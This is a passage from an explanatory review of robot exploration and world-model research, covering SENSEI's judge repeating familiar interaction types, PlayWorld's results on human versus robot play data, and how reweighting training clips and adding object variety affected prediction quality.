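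The judge also can't recommend kinds of interaction it has never seen. SENSEI tended to repeat whatever kinds were common in the first round of images. With the handwritten rule, it did best when those images came from an agent that already knew where objects were and had played with them in more complex ways. A second round of judgements, using images from SENSEI's own exploration, might gradually widen the range of interactions, though nobody has tested this either. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) presents GLANCE, a vision-language agent that explores to find evidence against its own beliefs instead of relying on fixed knowledge.

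### Variety without a target

Even truly varied data can be wasteful. In *PlayWorld*, a model trained on people's free play predicted missed grasps and collisions better than one trained on demonstrations. But it was the worst of the models tested at predicting how well policies would perform, and its videos were often blurry. The researchers suspect that people moved the robot in ways its policies never would. Robot play may have worked better partly because its varied movements were closer to those the policies would make.

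Human play can be a useful source of data. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports using about four hours of it to fine-tune a world model already trained on a large robot dataset. Policies that practised inside this model improved on four real tasks that weren't in the play data, after only three demonstrations of each. The two studies used different models and robots, so we can't tell why their results differed.

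Additional variety can also bring diminishing returns. PlayWorld trained a model on more kinds of objects, and its predictions improved for fruit and blocks it had never seen. The first third of the extra objects provided 69% of the total improvement for fruit and 78% for blocks.

Much of the robot play was also repetitive, with long stretches of the arm moving through empty space, so the researchers changed how often the model trained on each kind of clip. At first, half the training examples came from the fifth of clips that looked most like successful demonstrations. By the end, that share had fallen to 10%, and half came from the two groups that looked least like them. This improved predictions for most kinds of events without any new data, although the results depended noticeably on the settings.
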